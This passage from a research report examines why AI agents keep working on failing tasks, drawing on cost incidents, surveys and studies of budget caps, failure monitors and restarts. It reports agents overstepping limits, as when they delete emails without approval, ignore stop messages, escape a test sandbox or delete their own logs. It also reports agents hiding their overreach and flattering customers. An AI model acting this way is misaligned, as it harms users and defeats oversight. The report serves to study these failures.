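Some interventions may do harm, such as by interrupting an agent that was about to succeed or sending it in the wrong direction. This would make the true unattended rate higher than this formula gives. But people presumably step in because it usually helps.

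LongCLI-Bench tested the same agents with and without guidance from a person. GPT-5.3-Codex passed three times as many tasks with a person available as alone, and Opus 4.6 passed three and a half times as many. These tasks were unusually hard, so the gap may be smaller in everyday work. Agents working with a person also ran for two to three times as long, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

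The overstatement grows when an agent has to do several tasks in sequence. Suppose a job consists of five tasks like those in OpenAI's 4-to-8-hour group, and all five would succeed with people available to step in. If each task had an independent one in two chance of needing a rescue, the agent would finish the whole job unattended about 3 percent of the time. A one in two chance is pessimistic, since some interventions are unnecessary. If the chance were one in ten, the agent would finish the job unattended 59 percent of the time.

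A developer could measure the difference by giving the agent a random sample of ordinary tasks, with everything it needs at the start, and having nobody step in until it finishes. Some benchmarks already separate working alone from working with a person. *RealCLI* (October 2026) has one set of tasks that agents do alone from complete instructions, and another in which they work with a person who introduces information, constraints and decisions about risk along the way.

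## Incidents and surveys from agents in ordinary use

Unlike failures on a benchmark, an agent's failures in ordinary use cost someone money, and several people have published their bills. No researcher staged these incidents, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a simulation. But the evidence is often weak, because the full log of a run is rarely public and many accounts come from companies that sell ways to control agents.

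An agent can run up a large bill in two ways. It may continue after its results show that its approach is failing, which is a failure of detection or stopping. Or its work may be going well, but nobody has set a limit on how much it should do. A budget cap would limit the bill in both cases, but only the first case is evidence that agents don't notice when they are failing.

### The $50,000 ledger repair

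The best-known case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

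Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the same report. A global financial-services company had asked the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and had given it read and write access to its billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, the marker for an empty field, and its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record.

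Mandiant based the report on its own observations and those of Google's threat researchers, so it is a better source than a story passed around online. But neither Help Net Security nor Churchill names the company or the model, reproduces the agent's log, or explains how the run ended. Churchill, whose company Workloft works with AI agents, gives details second-hand.

The reported figures come to about $3.30 per call. By Wald's test, even an agent that expected only one attempt in ten to work should have concluded after 28 straight failures that its approach was losing. At one call per attempt, it would have spent about $93 by then. At 50 calls per attempt, it would have spent less than $5,000, under a tenth of the final bill.

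The same figures give some reason to doubt that the agent tried one fix after another. If it made 15,000 calls in an hour one at a time, each took less than a quarter of a second on average, and a language model call costing over $3 normally takes far longer. Probably either many of the calls ran at the same time or much of the cost came from something else, such as large database queries. An agent that launches hundreds of calls at once can spend a lot before it reads the first failure.

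Still, an hour gave the agent time to read many failures. If Churchill's account is right, the agent had a clear signal from the start and didn't act on it, so this is probably a failure of detection or stopping as well as a missing limit. Without the log, we can't tell whether the agent didn't notice it was failing or noticed and didn't stop.

Churchill blames the specification, because nobody had told the agent what would count as going too far, and argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the problem. That is true of tests that look for attackers, but Kraishan deliberately broke tools to see how agents responded, and a similar test with one corrupted record might well have exposed this loop before it reached a real ledger.

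Even a sensible spending limit might not have prevented the disrupted transactions, because the agent could change live databases and could have done damage on its first few attempts. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check would then apply.

### A loop during a holiday

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes a smaller bill from his own experience. He used OpenAI's Codex for personal and work projects. After a software glitch erased his Codex chats, he reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent ran on a computer he could reach only remotely, and he did not check it during the two weeks he then spent in Europe with a poor connection.

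The agent reviewed the same data over and over. Whenever Albergotti's credit ran low, his account automatically bought another $5 of credit, on some days more than 20 times. He had never set a limit on these purchases. He discovered them on the Sunday after he got back, when he owed just under $500. OpenAI did not refund him.

The cost is well attested because Albergotti paid it, but the cause is less certain. When he asked Codex what had happened, Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt, which Codex itself had written, "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run may be only a plausible guess. If this one is correct, the prompt may have told the agent to keep reviewing, in which case the agent was following a bad instruction.

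The more natural reading is that the agent failed to detect that it was making no progress. Rereading the same data without producing anything new is about as clear a sign of that as an agent can get. But compaction may have hidden the sign. If each summary left out that the agent had already reviewed the data, every review would have looked like the first. This would explain how an agent could repeat itself for days, though Albergotti does not mention compaction.

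A similar story shows why the size of a bill is a poor measure of an agent's failure. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, was using Claude to write and debug code over a weekend when he saw a $1,000 charge on his phone at a restaurant. His account bought credit $1,000 at a time, so the charge may have included credit the agent had not yet used.

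Jenkins thought that the agent's mistakes often caused the wasted spending, but he also said that users encourage a model to explore an idea until the work has drifted somewhere they never intended. In that case, the user and the model both fail to keep to the task. Nothing in his account suggests that the agent was stuck in a loop. His lack of a spending limit was a deliberate choice, since Maxio's staff did have limits.

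### The DN42 network scan

In May 2026, an agent tried to map DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the main account. The agent introduced itself to the network's volunteers as "a friendly AI agent" and asked them to register it, because its instructions did not allow it to write code in their repository. They closed the request and told it to read the registration guide. Its user had given it access to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and a deadline of the following week, when that access would expire.

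Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that an AI agent rented five large servers for a job that one server at $5 to $10 a month could have done. Each time the agent hit an error while setting them up, it started the same setup again without removing the servers and other equipment it had already created, so duplicates accumulated. After about a day, the user shut the agent down and reported a bill of $6,531.30. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, according to Cross.

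If this account of the retries is right, the agent failed to detect a costly problem, even though it got an error each time and could have listed the servers it was already renting. Choosing five large servers was a separate mistake, made before anything had failed. A cost estimate or a request for approval could have prevented it.

The price of the servers gives some support to the story of the duplicates. Servers of that type cost a little over $2 an hour each at Amazon's standard rates, so five would cost about $260 a day, a small fraction of the bill. The rest could have come from the duplicates or from outgoing data, which Amazon charges for separately. Lan Tian says people on the network fed the agent false information, tried to make it waste paid traffic, and set up tarpits, which are sites that feed a model endless useless text. Sabotage may therefore account for some of the bill.

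The sourcing is also weaker than the exact figure suggests. Kelly, on the blog of the software company Waxell, points out that readers must log in to see the agent's original request and that the message reporting the bill is missing from the mailing list's public archive. The evidence is therefore Lan Tian's account and what the user chose to report. Cross wrongly names Lan Tian, who wrote about the incident, as the person who ran the agent.

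Cross also describes the agent as having resisted shutdown, but the events in the article don't support this. The agent kept working when strangers tried to distract it, but an agent should not necessarily take orders from strangers. When its own user wanted to stop it, they did, writing afterwards "the cost too high". The user had noticed the approach was failing from charges on a card, which the agent may not have been able to see.

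### The session with 826 child tasks

The incident with the largest reported bill has the weakest evidence. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a Codex user who asked an agent on 10 July to check the interface of a software product. The agent created 826 further tasks, moved to a more expensive model, and expanded the job to include the product's servers, login system, audits and release. The user had no spending limit or alert.

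The $78,000 is an estimate, and the article includes no invoice, statement from OpenAI or first-hand account to support it. Its author had also already misidentified the main person in the DN42 case. Cross reports that 104 of the tasks recorded about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if the whole $78,000 paid for those tasks, the price would be about 53 cents per million tokens. That is low for a leading model unless it was mostly rereading stored text or the counters included the same text many times.

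Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs, leaving records that the tasks existed but few details of what happened in them. The claim is hard to check because the logs are gone.

Even if every detail of the account is accurate, the problem was a missing limit. The account contains no evidence that the child tasks were failing, and all 826 may have done useful work that the user had not asked for. An agent that was excellent at detecting failure could therefore have run up the same bill.

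The same article reports that OpenAI dealt with abnormal credit consumption by Codex in June 2026, and Albergotti's trip overlapped with the end of that month. If the report is correct, a fault in Codex could have added to his bill, though neither Cross nor Albergotti makes that connection.

One more figure circulates widely, a loop between agents that supposedly cost $47,000. It is unverified and should not count as evidence.

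| Case | Cost | Who attests it | How the run ended | Most likely type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | About $50,000 | Mandiant, through Help Net Security and Churchill | Not stated | Detection or stopping, and no limit |
| Albergotti's Codex agent | Just under $500 | The person who paid | After he noticed the charges | Probably detection, and no limit |
| DN42 scan | $6,531, later $1,894 | Lan Tian and the user's own reports | The user shut it down over the cost | Detection during setup, poor planning, and no limit |
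| 826 child tasks | About $78,000 (estimate) | Cross alone | Not stated | No limit on the scope of the work |

In the two cases with a known ending, the bill alerted the user. A company can have more trouble connecting a high bill to an agent, because the people who see the charges often don't understand the agent. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, who says that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review prompts. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in the problem, but the observation is plausible.

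### An agent that did not stop when told

In all of these cases, the user could stop the agent once they knew about the problem. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had more trouble stopping hers in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. She wrote on X that this had worked well on a small test inbox.

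Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. She believed the compaction summary had dropped her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting and archiving emails in bulk, and it continued after she sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end the program, and by then the agent had removed hundreds of emails from her inbox.

Yue witnessed the run and published screenshots, so there is little doubt about what the agent did. Her explanation is a reasonable inference, since Salle and colleagues also saw compaction lose written rules. On her account, losing a single rule was enough to cause the failure. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just told the agent what the instruction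 was.

It is less clear why the stop messages failed. The model may have read them and carried on, which would be a clear failure to stop, or the harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current work. These faults need different fixes, because even a perfectly obedient model would have continued if the messages never reached its context.

The approach also appeared to be working, because the agent's goal was to clear the inbox and the number of emails was falling as planned. This progress was harmful only because it broke the missing rule, so the agent could not have detected the problem by comparing results with expectations. A stop command that works outside the model, by ending its process or withdrawing its access to the email account, does not depend on what the context contains, but Yue could only give one from her desk.

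### Deliberate overreach in METR's collection

Some agents respond to an obstacle by going beyond the limits of their task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR scored each case on how far the agent went beyond its task (overreach) and what it did to hide this (deception). In 25 cases the agent overreached and hid it, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

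None of the 44 agents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Cross's account of the deleted Codex logs, if confirmed, might be an exception, depending on whether the agent deleted them to hide its actions or just to tidy up.

METR's collection is useful here mainly as a contrast, because it would leave out agents that are trying to do what their users want. That would exclude an agent that repeats a useless search all night, as well as the ledger agent and Albergotti's agent. But both kinds of failure can start when an agent's route to its goal is blocked and it keeps trying, since it may either repeat itself or look for a way around. Agents that look for a way around can reach outside systems. *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules* (Glinska, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped a restricted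 test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

Noticing failure can make an agent more likely to overreach, because it has to recognise that the permitted route is not working before it looks for a forbidden one. Better detection therefore helps only if the agent responds by stopping, asking or trying another permitted approach.

### Project Vend

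Incident reports usually describe a single run that ended badly, so they contain little evidence about whether an agent learns from its losses. Project Vend provides some evidence on this. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. It could search the web, and it could keep notes, which it needed because the full history would not fit in its context.

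The shop lost money. Claudius offered prices without checking what the products cost, and the shop's value fell most after Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also charged $3 for a soft drink that employees could get for free from a nearby fridge, and kept selling it at that price after a customer pointed this out.

The best evidence on learning comes from Claudius's discounts. Claudius gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius called the objection an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

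This is a knowledge-action gap in a real business, and it resembles the GLM-5 agent that criticised its own betting model three times without correcting it. Unlike that agent, Claudius had customers who wanted the old behaviour back and kept asking for discounts. Anthropic's explanation was that the model's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree. The company's account does not show whether Claudius lost track of its plan as its context changed or remembered the plan and agreed to discounts anyway.

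The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer Claude models ran it, with tools that showed what each item had cost and a procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Money-losing weeks mostly disappeared. Anthropic considered such procedures one of the most important changes.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds and store credits rose, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspected that the shop had begun to make money despite this agent. A supervisor based on the same kind of model as the agent it oversees probably shares many of that agent's weaknesses, including a tendency to please.

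The business improved after its losses, but people did much of the learning. Anthropic's staff worked out that Claudius was quoting prices without knowing its costs, then changed the tools and rules so that it had to check them. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in RetailBench, where agents reordered products without checking how many customers had returned them. The models changed at the same time as the tools, so the second phase cannot show how much each contributed or whether a newer Claude would have fixed its prices on its own.

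The Wall Street Journal tested the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, with customers who tried to break it. Reporters talked the agent into giving away nearly everything, including a games console, and the shop lost more than $1,000. They later used forged company documents to get the version with a chief executive to make everything free too. Few shops face customers like these, so the losses are little evidence of how an agent would do with ordinary ones. But they do show that a failure that seemed fixed in one office could return in another.

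### The Cognizant survey

The IT services company Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States, Britain and India who manage technology spending at firms with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these, 97 percent reported that an agent session had at some point exceeded its expected cost or activity. In 36 percent of firms, this had a material impact on the budget or on operations.

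The 97 percent figure is very weak evidence of how often agents fail, because a firm that has had one such session counts the same as a firm that has one every day. If each session has the same independent chance of overrunning, a firm that has run 100 sessions has a 97 percent chance of at least one overrun when the rate is about 1 in 29. For a firm that has run 10,000 sessions, a rate of about 1 in 2,850 gives the same chance. Large firms with active AI projects may have run far more than 10,000.

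Cognizant describes a runaway agent as one that repeats a failed step, loops on the same tool or collects more data than it needs. But a session can also overrun because the task was harder than anyone expected or the budget was a bad guess, so an overrun does not necessarily mean the approach was failing. The 36 percent figure is more informative because it at least excludes overruns that did not matter.

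Loop breakers were the least common of the automatic safeguards in the survey, with 32 percent of the firms having them. Forty-six percent had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person should step in. Cognizant concludes that companies have not built enough controls for this problem. It also sells AI Nexus, a product that it says makes AI costs visible and predictable.

We cannot tell from these figures whether loop breakers work. If 97 percent of firms had an overrun and 32 percent have loop breakers, then at least 29 percent have had an overrun and have loop breakers, which is at least nine in ten of the firms with loop breakers. Some of these firms probably installed them after an overrun. Others may already have had loop breakers that missed some cases, for example because the agent's calls were never quite identical. A useful follow-up would compare the number of costly sessions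 before and after each firm installed a loop breaker.

Cognizant recruited participants by email and accepted only people at director level or above who could see their firm's AI spending. Their firms probably run more agents than average and watch their costs more closely. A random sample of 250 would give the 36 percent figure a margin of error of about 6 points either way, but that margin does not account for who was invited or who replied. The survey ran from 27 August to 5 September 2026, soon after widely reported failures by OpenAI's agents. That timing may have made participants more likely to call a costly session a runaway.

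### Why incidents cannot give a rate

A failure becomes a published incident only if someone notices it, connects it to the agent and decides to talk about it, and if others find the story interesting enough to repeat. Albergotti noticed his agent's loop only because he paid by use. On a plan with a fixed monthly price, the same loop might have cost him nothing extra and gone unnoticed.

Premature completion seldom becomes a reported incident. The user may restart the agent or finish the job by hand, and there is no bill to draw attention to the failure. The strongest agents in OSWorld 2.0 often stopped early with most of their steps unused, yet none of the bills above came from an agent that stopped too soon. Incident reports therefore overstate agents' tendency to keep going when they should stop.

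The choice of sources also affects which incidents a collection contains. Of the 44 incidents in METR's collection, 24 were publicly reported, 21 of them in Anthropic's own documents about its models and 3 by OpenAI. Anthropic may have published more detail, so these counts don't show whose agents misbehave more. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, which had produced more than 100 cases of cheating, and METR picked those 18 because they were interesting.

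*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the data security company Cyera, covers 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or took unauthorised action. The text classes 19 of them as financial harm, which includes runaway bills and trading losses, but the chart shows 10. Financial harm therefore makes up either 14 or 7 percent of the collection. The collection leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong, so neither percentage measures how likely an agent is to lose its user's money.

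How much an incident should worry anyone depends on how many of those missing runs there were. The ledger agent cost its owner about $50,000 in an hour. If a failure like that happens once in every 1,000 runs, it adds $50 to the average cost of a run, which could make agents too expensive for many uses. At one failure in a million runs, it adds five cents.

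## Tested ways to make agents notice failure and stop

When a remedy works, it is also evidence of what was wrong. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek switched tools once Ye's short policy instructed them to, and Opus 4.6 built more careful betting strategies once it could read the experts' criteria. These models must already have had much of the ability they were failing to use, though the inference is weaker for Opus 4.6 because the betting criteria also supplied knowledge. A remedy that fails does not show that the ability was missing. RetailBench's two-stage routine kept shops open only five days longer on average, which could mean that the models lacked business skill or that the routine was the wrong one.

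Some remedies need no ability on the agent's part, and these are the easiest to install.

### Caps, step limits and loop breakers

Budget caps, step limits and loop breakers require no understanding of the task. A loop breaker, for example, keeps a short record of recent tool calls and halts the agent when the same call has produced the same result several times in a row.

The agent that tried to repair an accounting ledger made about 15,000 calls, which cost about $50,000 in total, or $3.33 each. If the calls were spread evenly over an hour, at just over four per second, a $500 cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or about 36 seconds. This assumes that the harness updated the total cost after each call. If it had used charges that the provider reported an hour late, the cap would have saved almost nothing.

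A cap ends any run that reaches it, whether or not the run is failing. It can therefore cut off a run that would eventually have passed, as Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *StopLoss*. It also misses failures that happen quickly. A KellyBench agent could lose most of its £220 on the first matchday, long before it reached any token limit.

Step limits help because failing runs tend to be longer, but they also end some runs that would have succeeded. The best evidence comes from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a step limit with a more elaborate monitor. The agent, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, worked on SWE-bench Verified. A limit set to end about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded caught 19.8 percent of the failing runs and saved 11.4 percent of all tokens. A tighter limit, set to end 25 percent of the runs that would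 have succeeded, caught 50.9 percent of the failing ones.

A loop breaker would have stopped Kimi K2.5 after a few of its 50 identical commands. Such loops seem to be rare, though. In Kraishan's trials, agents that kept calling the same tool nearly always changed the arguments. A breaker that ignores the arguments would catch more of these runs, but it would also halt an agent reading ten files in a row.

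Retrying a failed tool is not a good sign that a run will fail either. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models and found that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47 percent of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. A breaker should therefore also check that the result has stayed the same. Even then, it would miss an agent that makes sixty different edits while the same twelve tests keep failing. To catch that, the harness would need to count the failing tests, so someone would have to choose that measure of progress in advance.

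### Asking the agent whether it will succeed

An agent that knows it is failing could tell the harness. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when they are failing in *BAGEN*. They recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own run, and at every turn the model had to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or declare the task impossible.

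When asked, agents on failed runs mostly did not answer "impossible". Their predicted feasibility was still above 70 percent after they had used 60 percent of their budget, and they predicted failure only in the last 20 percent. The main problem for these models therefore seems to be detecting failure. A knowledge-action gap, where agents recognise failure but carry on anyway, would explain only the smaller number of cases in which the model expected to fail.

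Models that did a task well did not reliably predict failure well. Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, 75.8 percent, but scored 5.6 percent at detecting its failures, on a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Three other models scored zero. Those runs were short, averaging fewer than two turns for Opus, so the models had little feedback to learn from. On software repairs, which took longer, Opus scored 48.8 percent at detecting failures and Gemini 52.0 percent.

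Even imperfect answers can be useful if the harness acts on them. Lin and colleagues estimate that ending a run when the model answers "impossible" would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Stopping in the last 20 percent of a run could not save that much, so the savings presumably come from runs in which the model recognised failure earlier. Asking the model at every turn also uses tokens, and Lin and colleagues did not test it during live runs.

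The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on examples of such predictions, which raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5 to about 90 percent. They conclude that the model already had this ability before the training. But it may instead have learned how often it fails. On the box-pushing puzzles, a far larger Qwen model succeeded only 7 percent of the time, and a model with that success rate could be right 93 percent of the time by always predicting failure.

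### Permission to quit

Most agent instructions describe how to finish a task and do not mention giving up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of instructions on 12 models. The standard version did not mention quitting, the second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third listed situations in which it must quit, such as when it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

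The 144 simulated tasks involved bank accounts, medical records, door locks and the like, and their instructions left out important information. In one example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without saying which Alice Smith. One language model simulated the tools, and another scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Allowing agents to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while telling them when to quit raised it by 0.40. The table shows results for four models under the standard and detailed instructions.

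| Model | Runs in which it quit | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Bonagiri and colleagues describe the average loss of helpfulness, 0.03 points, as negligible. That average includes several open-weight models that hardly ever quit, so quitting could barely lower their helpfulness. For the six proprietary models alone, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 and safety rose by 0.64. The safety gain still outweighs the loss, and it suggests that those models could recognise many risky situations but did not stop by default.

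Every task was designed to be risky and unclear, so the study cannot show how often the same instructions would make an agent quit a task it should finish. Most helpfulness scores were also low to begin with, so an agent that quits 72 percent of its tasks and stays equally helpful was probably not accomplishing much in them.

The instructions also focus on harm more than lack of progress. An agent that rereads the same files all night meets none of the listed conditions, because rereading could not cause obvious harm. A rule for that case would have to mention lack of progress, and the agent would have to notice it.

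### Separate checkers

Another model might notice mistakes that the agent misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line terminal work, and biological data analysis. People marked the first mistake in each run, defined as the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Two annotators agreed on the step with a kappa of 0.73.

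After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5 percent of runs. It never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5 percent of runs, and when it did, an error message had usually prompted it. Noticing seems to have made little difference to recovery. In software engineering, agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18 percent of the time when they noticed and 16 percent when they did not. Agents may notice serious mistakes more often than minor ones, which would hide some of the benefit of noticing. Rahman and colleagues plausibly suggest that agents recovered more often in software engineering because tests catch errors the agent misses and confirm when a repair has worked.

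The researchers then asked six leading models to read the runs and find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software engineering, finding it in 26.8 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best in terminal tasks, with 32.3 percent. About half of the best models' answers were within three steps of the marked mistake. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but the models made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent of the failed runs. These models read finished runs, so a checker working during a run would have less information.

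Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on the marked runs, and report that it locates failures better than the larger models do. To test whether Scout is useful in practice, they had it choose among several finished attempts at the same task.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best attempt chosen by Scout | Best attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
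| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% |

Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so Scout's gain there is seven or eight tasks. The agent made about five attempts at each task, and none stopped early. Scout ranked the attempts by how likely each was to be correct, which does not require knowing where a run went wrong. This shows that a small checker can choose well among finished attempts, but the experiment did not test whether it could stop a failing run. Choosing among attempts is also impossible when each one changes something real, such as by ordering 800 packs of tissues, because the agent cannot discard the extra orders.

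### Whether the first mistake decides the outcome

Rahman and colleagues regard the first mistake as the decisive event in a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this idea by rerunning the agent. They took 47 failed attempts by Qwen3.6-27B at software repairs, restored the computer to its state at many points along each run, and let the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the value of that point,

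V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, remaining steps),

where h_t is the history up to step t. The cause of a failure should lie where V falls. Measuring one run this way took 331 continuations on average.

Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, then marked the first mistake, using the instructions from Rahman and colleagues' study. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the 162 marks were on the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did not do clearly better; at 5 of the 10 human marks that Shen and colleagues measured, the chance of success did not fall.

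Some of these misses may come from the measurement. With 16 continuations before and after a step, a small drop in the chance of success can easily go undetected. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step was decisive because the chance of success declined over several steps.

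The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28 percent of the way through the run, and in 35 of 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The agent was usually just reading files when it adopted a wrong idea about the cause of the problem. In one run, its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after a search led it to the wrong part of the program. No error message appears when this happens, so a monitor that waits for failed tests will detect the mistake late.

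### Ending a run early

A monitor that can predict that a run will fail does not need to find the decisive step. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to predict failure from the task description and the agent's last eight steps. When they set it to stop about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 30.5 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs and saved 20.4 percent of the tokens. When they let it stop 25 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 68.3 percent of the failing runs and saved 49.0 percent of the tokens. It did clearly better than a step limit that stopped the same share of successful runs. It also worked on other models without further training, though it caught fewer failures on Gemini 3 Flash.

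*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted failure even earlier, from the first round of interaction. It used the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it produces text. The model has received so little feedback by then that these activations probably reflect how hard the task is for it more than any awareness of a mistake. Most companies that rent a model from its developer cannot use this method.

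One way to judge such a monitor is by the average number of steps the agent takes per success. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 100 steps each, and 50 would fail. A check at step 40 halts 30 of the failing runs and 3 of those that would have succeeded. Each halted run saves 60 steps, so the check saves 1,980 of 10,000 steps and loses 3 of 50 successes. The average falls from 200 steps per success to about 171.

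This saves 660 steps for each lost success. The trade is worthwhile if someone can rerun the three lost tasks, but not if a lost success means a missed deadline. The saved steps are enough for about 20 new runs, and if 15 percent of those runs succeeded, they would replace the lost successes.

The same monitor is much less useful for a more reliable agent. If only 10 of the 100 runs would fail, and the monitor still halts 60 percent of failing runs and 6 percent of sound ones, it halts about 6 failing runs and 5 sound ones. It then barely reduces the number of steps per success, from 111 to 110. A company should recheck its monitor whenever it switches to a better model.

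These figures leave out the cost of running the monitor, which can determine whether it is worth using. Liang and colleagues compared StopLoss, a set of small trained models that check the agent every three steps, with leading models doing the same job. The researchers replayed finished runs on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and calculated what each monitor would have cost and saved.

| Agent | Monitor | Failing runs stopped | Successes kept | Change in cost per success |
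|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 5.0% | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 90.8% | +8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.2% | 91.8% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.0% | 100.0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 32.3% | 95.7% | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting failure, but its checks cost more than they saved. Less frequent checks or lower prices could change that. StopLoss was cheap because its small models read only the last three steps and produced a score in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. But it stopped very few failing runs on these tasks. It was trained on runs by GPT models, and it stopped none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 99 failing runs.

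On a harder set of 213 tasks, StopLoss cut GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per success by 24.2 percent. But it also stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have solved their task, keeping only 72.2 percent of the successes. These figures imply that total spending fell by about 45 percent. Someone who needs the repairs done would probably prefer to pay for the full runs, so a monitor can lower the cost per success and still be harmful.

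### Starting again

A harness can stop a failing run and start a new one instead of giving up on the task. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks with five runs each. In one version, the new run started from scratch. In the other, it had a clean context but could inspect the stopped run's code changes and choose whether to apply them. The monitor was set so that it would wrongly stop about 25 percent of sound runs. The run counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

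| | Start from nothing | Start with the old edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 194 | 194 |
| Failing runs rescued | 23 of 114 | 33 of 114 |
| Sound runs lost | 22 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Final success rate (66.6% without a monitor) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Restarting from scratch rescued about as many runs as it lost, so a clean context did little good by itself. This agrees with the direct tests of fresh contexts described earlier. Keeping the edits helped because it preserved useful work without the reasoning that had misled the agent. Wang, Lyu and colleagues had noticed that long written summaries of a stopped run tended to make the new agent repeat the same faulty reasoning.

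The version with edits also used more tokens, partly because it let the stopped agent finish its next set of changes. The study does not compare this version with another use of the same number of tokens, such as making second attempts at some tasks and using a checker to choose between the attempts.

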